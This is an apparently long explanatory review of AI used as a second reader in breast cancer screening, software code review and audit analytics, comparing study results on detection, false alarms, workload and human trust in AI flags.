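Warren and colleagues tested whether an AI system made by Google could replace the second reader, using the mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. They paired the first reader's original decision once with the second reader's and once with the AI's. Under the centres' rules, 8,732 cases needed arbitration, and a pair drawn from 22 accredited readers settled each one. The pair looked at the woman's current and earlier mammograms, then at the initial opinions. In the AI version, they also saw boxes around the areas the system found suspicious, but no score or explanation. Most earlier studies had worked out the result of arbitration from old records, so they could not measure how people respond to an AI's flag.

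The table follows the women for 39 months. In the "before" columns, a woman counts as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the original screening found (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
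| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, one human reader and the AI flagged 17% more cancers than two human readers (473 against 403), but after arbitration they flagged less than 3% more (356 against 347). Replacing the second reader with AI passed the study's test of being no worse than two human readers, but nearly all of the earlier detection that the AI seemed to offer was lost in arbitration.

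The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI. The 100% in the first row is true by definition, since the original screening could find a cancer only if a reader had recalled the woman. Nobody recalled women based on the AI's result alone, so a tumour that only the AI flagged counts as a false alarm unless it was found within 39 months.

### The 93 overruled cancers

The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared between rounds, and 52 were found at the next round. In Google's own summary, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) describe these decisions as mistakes and call for work on building experts' trust and explaining the AI's results.

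The arbiters arguably trusted the system too little. Of the 84 cancers whose position was known, the AI had boxed 24 correctly and marked nothing else. In another 20 it had boxed the cancer along with other areas, and in four women with more than one cancer it had boxed one correctly and marked the wrong place for another. So in 48 cases the arbiters were shown a box around a real cancer and still did not recall the woman. If they had recalled those 48 women and further tests had confirmed every cancer, the total would have risen from 356 to 404.

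The arbiters also seem to have been more skeptical of the AI than of each other. Of the cancers diagnosed later that at least one reader had flagged, arbiters recalled 21 of 51 (41%) when both readers were human and 31 of 124 (25%) when one was the AI. Only one of the 22 arbiters had used AI before. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. In the laboratory experiment on AI first readings, radiologists had likewise dismissed 13 correct AI flags on cancers and no correct human flags.

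But the arbiters did not know which flags were right. Only one in 26 of the AI flags they rejected was on a woman with cancer, and accepting them all would have more than doubled the number of healthy women recalled. In the other 36 of the 84 cases, every box was in the wrong place. The 84 cases also had more stray boxes, an average of 1.27 per woman compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer.

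Earlier mammograms probably misled the arbiters as well. They had one for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with about half of all the cases they arbitrated with AI, and in roughly two thirds of those they said it had changed their decision. A spot that looks the same as it did three years earlier is usually harmless, and the arbiters knew that the system did not compare a mammogram with earlier ones. Twelve of the 21 arbiters said they found the AI unreliable when there were earlier images.

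On balance the arbiters' caution looks reasonable, but the 24 clean hits look like a real loss. The arbiters had no way to tell those 24 from the thousands of false flags that looked much the same. Warren and colleagues suggest three changes, which they did not test: showing the system's confidence in each box and the kind of abnormality found, letting the system use earlier images, and telling readers afterwards which flags were right.

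### Fewer readings, more arbitrations

Replacing the second reader halved ordinary readings, from 91,204 to 45,602, but raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall. The system could not process the mammograms of another 8.7% of women, such as those with breast implants. Two people would still have to read these, so the overall reduction in readings would be 46%.

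Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, and they report savings in reading time of 36% and 44% at the two centres. Applying the same assumption to their published counts gives about 33% and 34%, so they may have counted something differently. The lower figures are close to the 32% that their colleagues calculated for a larger group of women. Either way the saving is large, but not all staff would benefit. In some services radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations, so replacing the second reader would save their time and add to the work of senior staff.

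How much replacing a reader changes the number of arbitrations depends heavily on the threshold. In the studies Sossavi and colleagues list, the change ranged from a 21% fall to a 305% rise. In the Australian study that found the 305% rise, a stricter threshold reduced it to 113%.

### Cancers that only the second person had found

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system on a larger group, 115,973 women at five British services, and compared it with the original first readers. Of the cancers diagnosed over 39 months of follow-up, the AI flagged 54.1% and the first readers 43.7%. The AI also marked slightly more women for recall (6.5% against 5.5%). The cancer counts at two of the five services almost match those from the London centres, so the two studies probably include many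 of the same women and are not fully independent.

Kelly and colleagues then modelled what would happen if the AI replaced one of the two human readers. Before arbitration, the person and the AI flagged 231 cancers that the two people had missed. But they missed 40, or about 4%, of the cancers the two people had flagged, and 35 of those 40 were invasive or high-grade. The net gain was 191 cancers, but that would not have helped the 40 women whose cancers went unflagged because the AI had replaced a human reader.

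The model estimates an 18 to 20% rise in cancers detected, depending on the service's arbitration rules. This is almost certainly too high, because the model stops before arbitration. The London study had a similar increase before arbitration, but its arbiters' decisions removed most of it.

The AI did best on women attending their first screening. It marked 7.1% of them for recall, compared with 11.8% for the first readers, and still flagged slightly more cancers. At later rounds, human readers have an advantage over the AI because they can consult earlier mammograms, but these women have none. A service could start by using the AI for first screenings, although neither study tested that arrangement with live arbitration.

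Kelly and colleagues also ran the system at 12 London screening sites in 2023 and 2024, on 9,266 women whose care it did not affect. They had set its threshold using mammograms from around 2016. In the first weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers made the threshold stricter, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. A newer model of X-ray machine seems to have been one cause of the high rates. In the older images, the system flagged 10.9% of women scanned on that model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

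Recall rates are known within days, so the researchers used them to adjust the threshold, but they cannot show whether the stricter setting misses more cancers.

### An extra read after the humans

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI project in Aberdeen, which used an AI system called Mia as a backup in live care and covered 10,889 women in 2023. Two people read each mammogram as usual, with a third settling disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's result. Staff saw it only if the AI recommended recalling a woman whom the human readers had cleared. Two or three senior readers then looked at her mammogram again, with the suspicious areas outlined.

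The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had cleared. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra read increased the number found by 10.4%. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade.

Only 0.8% of the flags led to a cancer, half the precision of the weaker checker in the imaginary office. The arrangement was workable because rejecting a flag took little time. The reviewers dealt with 63% of the flags within 30 seconds and 90% within a minute. Even if every review had taken the maximum time in its band, the total would have been about 18 hours. With three people in the room, that is about five person-hours per cancer found.

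Reviewers most often dismissed a flag because the area had not changed since the last mammogram (54% of cases). That reasoning may have misled the London arbiters in some of the overruled cases. Nobody yet knows how often it was wrong in Aberdeen, because the report was published before three years of follow-up were complete. In London, about 3.3% of the flags that arbiters rejected were for women whose cancer was found later. The same rate in Aberdeen would mean around 40 cancers among the 1,290 dismissed flags, but this is only a rough estimate because the two systems and their thresholds differ.

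It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from a second look by senior staff. In the routine process, an arbiter had already reviewed four of the 11 cancers and cleared them. The reviewers were also told to recall women with subtle changes. A comparison group in which the same senior staff reviewed cases without AI marks would have separated the two effects.

Ordinary software problems kept many women out of the project. A coding error stopped the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the system could not read the images of another 1,260. The 10.4% would be smaller across everyone who attended, because the backup could not protect the women it didn't reach.

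A Hungarian project used an AI system in the same position. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) reports 24 extra cancers from 70 extra recalls, or about one cancer for every three extra recalls, compared with one for every five in Aberdeen. Before live use, the team chose a stricter threshold to keep the number of reviews manageable for staff, which cut the share of women flagged from 11% to 7%.

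Pathology laboratories can add a check at the same point. The biopsy slide remains available after the pathologist signs the report, so software can check a scanned copy and raise an alert if it finds cancer in a case reported as benign. In 2020, Pantanowitz and colleagues described such a system in routine use for prostate biopsies at an Israeli laboratory. A pathologist can correct a signed report, but the alert is much less useful once the patient's doctors have acted on the original.

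### Replacing a reader or adding one

ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study of 55,581 women, allows the most direct comparison because it tested both arrangements on the same women. Its figures below come from the review by Sossavi and colleagues. Each cell compares the arrangement with two human readers alone. The cancer totals cannot be compared between studies because the London study counts cancers that appeared within 39 months, while the other two count only those found at screening.

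| Study | Role of the AI | Cancers | Women recalled | Ordinary readings by people | Arbitrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one radiologist | 261 against 250 | 2.80% against 2.93% | Halved | 21% fewer |
| Warren and colleagues | Replaces the second reader | 356 against 347 | 3.9% against 4.2% | Halved | 53% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Joins two radiologists | 269 against 250 | 3.1% against 2.93% | Unchanged | 38% more |
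| GEMINI | Follows two readers | 117 against 106 | 5.0% against 4.5% | Unchanged | 1,345 extra reviews |

When AI replaces the second human reader, people have far less reading to do and about as many cancers are found as before. Adding AI to the two human readers leads to more cancers being found, but also to more women being recalled, and it doesn't reduce the amount of human reading.

In the Swedish study, one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists with AI found 269, so the second radiologist added eight cancers in 55,581 readings, or one in about 7,000. An ordinary reading took 25 to 59 seconds in the British studies. At that rate, each of those eight cancers would take roughly 50 to 115 hours of reading to find, compared with about five hours in Aberdeen for each cancer the AI added. The populations differ and eight is a small number, but the gap is wide enough to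 suggest that a service short of radiologists has better uses for their time than a full second reading of every mammogram.

A service can also combine the two roles. In the main plan that de Vries and colleagues chose in advance, the AI replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader both rate a mammogram as normal. A second person reads the rest, and the AI's remaining flags go to senior readers at the end. They calculated that this would have found all 117 cancers without raising the recall rate, and would have cut human readings by 31% if one person reviewed these flags or by 19% if three did.

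This plan avoids Kelly and colleagues' 40 lost cancers only if the AI flags every cancer that the first reader misses and the second would have caught. It did so in Aberdeen, but there were only 106 cancers, so by the rule of three the true loss could still be nearly 3%. The part of the plan that saves work was also only simulated, and a first reader who knows that nobody else will look at most normal mammograms may read them differently.

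### The German safety net

Germany's PRAIM study used AI differently, as a backup during the radiologist's own reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The system labels mammograms that it classifies as normal with high confidence. If a radiologist clears a mammogram that the system classifies as suspicious with high confidence, a "safety net" warning prompts the radiologist to look again. The system provides no assessment of the mammograms in between.

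Warnings therefore appear only when the person and the AI disagree, an arrangement that none of the laboratory experiments tested. There should be fewer false warnings than in London or Aberdeen, because the system has to be confident before it raises one. The warning also reaches the person who made the decision while the case is still open. This costs less than convening a panel, but it relies on people reversing their own decisions, which radiologists in the laboratory rarely did.

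Sossavi and colleagues report that cancer detection was 17.6% higher with the AI and that the recall rate did not change. This gain is much bigger than the gains from replacing the second reader in London or Sweden, but it is harder to interpret. Radiologists could choose whether to read a mammogram with the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment did not remove. The 17.6% figure also combines the effects of the safety net and the "normal" labels.

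The "normal" labels are the riskier half of the design. Sossavi and colleagues report that the median reading time fell from 67 to 39 seconds. Radiologists may have saved that time on mammograms that needed little attention, or they may have looked less carefully wherever the system flagged nothing, as the British film readers seem to have done with the older software. Only the interval cancers among women with a "normal" label could show which explanation is right.

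### British policy and the EDITH trial

The NHS programme still requires two human readers. The UK National Screening Committee's *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021) described a review that found people were still better than AI at spotting possible cancers. In 2023 the committee invited researchers to run a prospective study. De Vries said in 2026 that the committee still did not recommend AI in the programme, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), a sponsored article about GEMINI.

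The prospective study, a randomised trial called EDITH, is now under way. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that it began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to about 30 sites. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

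ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, sets out the design. EDITH will include 660,000 women and randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three arrangements:

- Two people read each mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it, and the AI replaces the second reader.
- The AI reads first. One person then reads the mammograms it rates as low-risk and two people read those it rates as high-risk, all of them knowing the AI's rating. Those with the very highest scores always go to arbitration.

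In EDITH, each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random. Women whose images the AI cannot read will have two human readers but will still count in the group they were assigned to, so the results will include the kind of cases that the London and Aberdeen figures leave out. No group will have the AI as an extra reader after two people, so EDITH will not test the way Aberdeen used AI in live care.

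The EDITH trial's target is at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. The extra read in GEMINI only just met the cancer target, while replacement found only about 0.2 extra cancers per 1,000 in both London and Sweden. If arbiters in EDITH behave as they did in London, the replacement group will probably miss the cancer target but save a large share of the readings. That might still be enough to change practice, since Zhang reports that the NHS will adopt AI-supported reading only if it proves as safe and effective as the present system, which is an easier standard to meet than finding more cancers.

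The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so the first results will not settle whether the arrangements are safe. Recruitment runs until November 2028, and the final analysis needs more than three years of follow-up, so a full count of the cancers each arrangement missed is unlikely before the end of 2031.

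## Automated code review in working software teams

Most of the evidence on AI code review in working teams is a count of how programmers responded to the AI's comments. Teams have these responses within hours or days, whereas cancer screening programmes wait years to learn which cancers their readers missed. But a programmer can reject a correct comment or act on a wrong one, so these responses are much weaker evidence of accuracy than the biopsies used in screening.

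### How an AI reviewer works

Most early AI reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This made reviews fast, but a change that looks harmless can break something elsewhere. For example, if a function starts returning an empty result, the fault shows only in other files that depend on it.

A current automated reviewer can search all of a project's code. It reads a change, finds the code that depends on it, and identifies a possible fault, such as that the change could make the program crash when a list is empty. It can then run the code to check. If the fault seems real, it posts a comment on the relevant line, often with a suggested correction.

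OpenAI's reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, can read the repository and run code. They had people judge its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further. GitHub rebuilt its Copilot reviewer along similar lines in March 2026 and lists less noise as one of the benefits in *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026).

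The internet company Cloudflare divides code review among several AI agents. According to its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), its engineers first tried existing AI review tools but found them too inflexible for a company of its size. They then gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs, but it made many vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that did not exist. The present system uses up to seven specialised reviewers, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent merges duplicate findings, rereads the code to check uncertain findings, and drops those that seem speculative or wrong.

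Cloudflare's engineers found that the most useful instructions were about what not to flag. The security reviewer, for instance, has to ignore risks that depend on unlikely conditions. In 30 days the code review system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes and made about 1.2 findings per review, a number the engineers deliberately kept low. Cloudflare does not report how many findings were right or how many faults the system missed.

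### Why OpenAI put precision first

OpenAI's team also accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Their formula from the theory section weighs the saving from a correct finding against the effort of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. They argue mainly that people bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then protects nobody. Suppose one reviewer flags 60% of bugs but only half the programmers still read it, while another flags 40% and nine in ten still read it. Programmers can then fix 30% of bugs with the first and 36% with the second.

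How much an automated reviewer should report depends on the code, and Trębacz and colleagues call their own setting "an opinionated guess". Teams can use written instructions to have the reviewer report only the most certain and serious faults, everything it finds, or something in between. A payment system might justify reporting everything.

Google had prioritized precision years earlier in static analysis, in which software looks for known patterns of error without running the program. Its engineers wrote in 2018 that a check shown during code review should have fewer than 10% "effective false positives", meaning warnings that programmers saw but did not act on, even if the warnings were technically correct.

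OpenAI's reviewer would fail that test, because 47% of its comments on human-written code lead to no change. But a static check usually concerns one narrow pattern, so a programmer can dismiss its warning easily and gains little by acting on it. A comment on faulty logic can prevent a much more serious error, which justifies a lower precision under OpenAI's formula.

Precision is also hard to measure. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers hired to evaluate the comments found them hard to judge on code they did not maintain. More than once, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. A programmer with less time would have dismissed it, and a correct comment would have been recorded as a false alarm.

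### Human-written and AI-written changes

OpenAI reports that authors changed the code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a code change.

The gap could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on AI-written code, or that people take less care with code they did not write. A separate test gives some support to the first explanation. Trębacz and colleagues took faults in OpenAI's own code that people had already confirmed, and varied how much computation the reviewer could use to look for them. The reviewer found a larger share of the faults in human-written code, and cutting the computation reduced the share it found more for AI-written code. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, which is less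 of a concern when a person wrote the code.

All the faults in that test came from comments by an earlier AI reviewer, so the test contains nothing that reviewer missed. If the new reviewer raises something that is not on the list, a person has to examine it to tell whether it is a real fault or a false alarm. The test is therefore a poor guide to the catch rate on errors that nobody has found yet, which is the figure that matters most for a second reader.

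### Why the training verifier is a different tool

AI companies also use automatic checkers to score a model's attempts at writing code during training. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this checker should not be the one companies ship as a code reviewer. In training, it makes sense to flag anything doubtful, because a false alarm takes up no programmer's time, while a missed fault rewards the model for bad code. The training checker can also have extra information about the task, so it does not have to guess what the code is for.

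A deployed AI reviewer has to infer the programmer's intentions from incomplete descriptions and changing conventions, and every false alarm takes up someone's attention. One tool with one operating point would probably do at least one of the jobs badly. The team also warns that a model trained too hard to satisfy a verifier can pick up overcautious or stylised habits, which would irritate the people reading its reviews.

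### Suggestions that programmers adopt

Independent researchers have found much lower acceptance in public projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. AI agents started 155,397 of these conversations, and all but 928 of those concerned changes submitted from a person's account. The study is therefore the best large source on AI review of human-written code, although an AI may have drafted some of the code that people submitted.

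Projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions also made the code longer and more complex than the adopted human ones did. In 85 to 87% of the conversations that an AI agent started, nobody replied to its first comment.

AI suggestions were not necessarily three times as likely to be wrong. The agents made more suggestions than people did, and many may have been correct but trivial. Human reviewers can also often withhold approval until the author makes the change. Still, over half of the AI comments on human-written code at OpenAI led to changes, so the low figure in public projects suggests that the tool and setting matter a good deal. The two figures were also measured differently, since OpenAI counted any code change after a comment, while Zhong and colleagues counted adopted suggestions.

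Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared merge rates for code changes written by AI coding agents. Teams merged 45.2% of the 281 changes that only AI agents had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Because the sample contains only AI-written changes, it is weak evidence about human-written work. The result is also only a correlation, since people may choose to review the changes they already want. Nor does a lower merge rate necessarily mean worse review, because a reviewer who correctly talks a team out of merging bad code also lowers the rate.

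The same study attributes many of the abandoned changes to noisy comments. In 60% of the 98 abandoned changes that had only AI reviewers, fewer than a third of the comments contained words associated with serious problems. But the study did not analyse the comments on merged changes, and those could have been just as noisy.

### Comments that programmers close

Many studies count a comment as successful if someone marks the discussion as resolved. By that measure, AI reviewers do much better. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by three AI agents in 341 Python projects, without separating human-written from AI-written code. People or agents had resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

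| Study | Who wrote the code | What it counted | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | People | Comments followed by a code change | 53% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex | Comments followed by a code change | 46% | Not reported |
| Zhong and colleagues | Almost all from people's accounts | Code suggestions adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Not separated | Discussions marked as resolved | 71.4% | Not studied |
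| Chowdhury and colleagues | AI agents | Changes merged | 45.2% | 68.4% |

The three agents comment on different things, so their ranking does not show which one finds faults best. About 88% of the resolved comments by Cursor and Codex concerned faults in what the code does, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's other comments were about documentation or alternative approaches. Across the three agents, people accepted 74% of the comments on style, documentation and structure and 67% of those on faults, so an agent can raise its score by commenting mostly on the former. Comments that included a ready-made correction were also accepted more often than those that did not (75.5% compared with 64.6%).

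Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that were still open after a programmer had replied. In 112 of them, the programmer said that the code was that way on purpose. One team, for example, wanted the program to fail with an error where the agent had suggested handling a missing value. In 67, the agent was wrong. But in 114, the programmer had agreed with the comment, and often had already fixed the problem, without closing the discussion, so an open discussion does not prove that the comment was bad. More than nine in ten of the unresolved comments had no reply, so the reasons most of them were left unresolved are unknown.

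Since August 2026, people closing a Copilot comment on GitHub have been able to mark it as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", according to GitHub (2026). The records now distinguish accepted comments from rejected ones, though "Addressed" still records only what the programmer believes.

### When the fault outlives the discussion

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) shows how a fault can remain after a review discussion is closed. Suppose a function should reject any quantity that is not positive, and a reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The programmer first reformats the line, which makes the comment look out of date but fixes nothing. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third version moves the check into a helper function and correctly rejects both. Later, someone edits the helper and the program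 accepts zero again, although nobody has touched the line the reviewer commented on.

Alenezi built 441 short histories of this kind from 12 types of fault and tested every version to see whether the fault was still there. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in 460 of the 631 cases where the fault remained. Running the reviewer's own example as a test worked better, but it passed every partial repair. Running three tests for each fault, and repeating them whenever relevant code changed, reduced the error rate to 11%. Testing only until the first success missed every fault that came back.

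These error rates depend on the histories Alenezi chose to build, many of which include cosmetic edits, so they do not estimate how often real programmers close a discussion without fixing the fault. GitHub's own method also differs from the simple rule. Alenezi has proposed a study of real projects but has not carried it out. Until someone does, a resolution rate is best read as a record of how people handled the comments.

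With Cloudflare's reviewer, this is more than a measurement problem, because the system closes discussions itself. When a programmer submits a new version, the system rechecks its earlier findings and closes those it considers fixed. It also treats a finding as resolved if the programmer replies "won't fix". If the programmer disagrees, the system reads the explanation and either gives way or argues back. Cloudflare does not report how often the system gives way to a programmer who is wrong. The medical experiments on deference found this failure in several models.

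### Changes that no person reviews

Some companies now let the AI's judgement replace a human review. Since September 2026, GitHub has let Copilot approve changes where an administrator permits it. The option is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Cloudflare's system approves changes and can block those with serious problems. Programmers overrode it on only 0.6% of changes, but they seldom needed to because it approves a change even when it has raised a single warning.

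Meta has published the most data. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that merges low-risk changes automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. A human-written change has to pass several filters:

- The author must have enough experience and belong to a team with someone on call for problems.
- The change must not touch sensitive files, open-source code or code under financial-reporting controls.
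- A model trained to predict production incidents must rank it among the safest 5% of changes, unless the organisation has chosen another limit.
- An AI reviewer must find no sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole.

If a change passes the automated checks, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. Changes that pass a stricter set of checks can skip the later review too. Changes written by bots go through a separate process, with looser risk limits for bots that have a good record.

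RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the rate of reverts (changes undone after merging) and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents of changes outside the system. Adams and colleagues do not give the underlying rates. The totals mix human-written changes with those from bots, and include about 200,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge.

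The comparison cannot show that automatic review is safer than human review, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. In an example from Adams and colleagues, their risk model could flag the riskiest 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would include the remaining 40% of incident-causing changes, so their incident rate would be about one thirteenth of the flagged group's. Sorting alone would produce that difference, whoever reviews the code. RADAR adds further filters, so an even larger difference is not surprising.

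A fairer test would be to send a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers as well, and compare the faults that surface later in each half. Adams and colleagues did not do this, but they report that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This finding is more relevant than the fiftyfold gap, though it rests on the company's own judgement in hindsight.

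Tracking reverts and incidents also misses much of the harm. Programmers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and some faults never cause an incident. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of another company, warns that the share of reverts can fall just because the number of changes has grown, and that this measure does not capture code becoming harder to maintain.

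RADAR's results suggest that most of the danger at Meta lies in changes that a risk model can pick out in advance, so human review of the changes it rates safest probably prevents few incidents. Reviewers could spend that time on riskier code.

### Tone, tension and overreliance

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Only 9% of those invited took part, and their answers cover reviews of both human-written and AI-written code. Of those who used AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, but many also reported that problems occurred at least half the time.

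| Problem with AI review | Developers who met it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| The AI's comments missed some important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| The author expressed frustration with the comments | 19% |

The length and number of comments caused much of the social tension. One developer was embarrassed when an AI agent acting for him posted many questionable comments on a colleague's change, and he took it personally when the same thing happened to him. Another stopped his agent from posting by itself after colleagues complained, and now sorts through its comments first. One interviewee said that people ignored the company's review bot because its early versions had been so noisy, which supports OpenAI's case for precision.

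AI can also make criticism easier to take. More developers agreed than disagreed (31% against 12%) that authors now take comments on their code less personally. One interviewee said a reviewer can tell the author "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me". Authors may also mind criticism less because an AI wrote the code, so this benefit might be smaller for human-written work. But some authors who see an AI review conclude that no person has looked at their change.

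Wrong comments can introduce faults as well as waste time. One developer described people changing correct code, and breaking it, because of AI comments that sounded plausible but made no sense. Each of those changes would count as a success in a measure like OpenAI's 53%.

Overreliance is harder to see because it shows up in what people stop checking. Trębacz said in her talk that people were already starting to rely on the reviewer to verify code, and warned that they could come to assume code is safe to release once the reviewer approves it. Her team tracks how often merged changes later need bug fixes and reports that this has become less common, but gives no figures. The decline is encouraging, but faults that both the reviewer and a less careful colleague miss could still be increasing unnoticed. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI review mostly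 stayed near the lines it had flagged.

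## Audit analytics and the checking of whole ledgers

An auditor checks accounts that a company's finance staff have prepared. Software can now read the whole ledger and flag entries for the auditor, who decides what to do about each one. Auditors look for material misstatements, which are errors or frauds large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts, so correctly flagging a trivial error helps them little.

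Auditors have traditionally tested a sample. If 200 lines in a million-line ledger are wrong, a random sample of 60 lines has about a 1.2% chance of including any of them. If all 60 are right, then by the rule of three, the error rate could still be up to 5%, or 50,000 lines. Auditors also pick out large or risky items, which improves their chances, but they will usually miss a false entry that looks ordinary.

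### From a sample to every line

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, describes newer methods in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). The simplest tests apply a rule to every line, such as flagging all sales above a set amount, all entries by certain employees, or all sales whose shipping date differs from the invoice date.

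Other tests check relations that should hold between records. A sale should increase either cash or what customers owe, so software can flag a sale booked against an unrelated account. It can also match every payment to an invoice and an approved order, or compare a landlord's rental income with the number of flats and the usual rent.

In anomaly scoring, a model learns what entries usually look like and scores each one by how far it departs from that pattern, so it doesn't need a rule for each kind of error. KPMG's tool scans millions of entries this way, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). But an unusual entry is not necessarily wrong. The sale of an office building may score high and be correct. False entries can also look normal if a manager invents a similar sale every month.

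Testing every line also cannot make up for bad records. If someone invents both a sale and its shipping record, the two will match. The PCAOB therefore notes that auditors may still have to examine a sample of outside evidence, such as customers' orders and payments. A debt that nobody entered has no line to flag, just as a fact omitted from a clinical note cannot be checked by reading the note's statements. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion* (2020) reports that auditors caution that testing everything does not increase the assurance they can give.

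### What the flags cost to follow up

Suppose an anomaly detector scores the same million lines, and the auditor needs 15 minutes to investigate each flag. The table compares two thresholds using invented catch rates.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lines flagged | 5,000 (0.5%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| Wrong lines among them | 120 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Precision | 2.4% | 10% |
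| Time to investigate | 1,250 hours | 125 hours |
| Time per wrong line found | 10.4 hours | 2.5 hours |

Lowering the threshold finds 70 more wrong lines but takes about 16 hours for each one, which is worthwhile only if some of them involve large sums.

Using many tests at once makes the list of flagged lines much longer. If ten unrelated rules each flag 0.5% of lines, together they flag nearly 49,000 lines. Investigating these one by one would take more than 12,000 hours.

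Auditors can shorten the work by grouping flags that have the same cause. In an example from the PCAOB, many customer payments differ from their invoices only because exchange rates moved. The auditor can confirm that explanation for the whole group. If exchange rates explained 4,000 of the 5,000 flags in the table, reviewing the remaining 1,000 would take 250 hours. However, a false entry that resembles the harmless ones could pass with them.

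### How auditors respond to the flags

False alarms can also reduce auditors' professional scepticism, their readiness to question and investigate. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) varied an analytics tool's rate of false alarms in an experiment with practising auditors, who were less sceptical when the rate was higher. Consistently rewarding scepticism helped overall, but not when false alarms were common.

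This response is partly reasonable, because at a precision of 2.4%, an auditor who expects an innocent explanation will be right about 98 times in 100. The harm comes from accepting that explanation without evidence. Since rewards did not solve the problem, firms probably have more to gain from reducing false alarms than from urging auditors to be vigilant.

In an experiment summarised by NC State (2025), auditors who had inherited a test were less likely to act on its warning of possible fraud than those who had helped develop it. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of ownership. A short memo explaining how colleagues had developed the test reduced the effect. The effect matters because large firms usually develop their tools centrally, so most auditors who use them had no part in the design.

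### Contrary evidence from an AI

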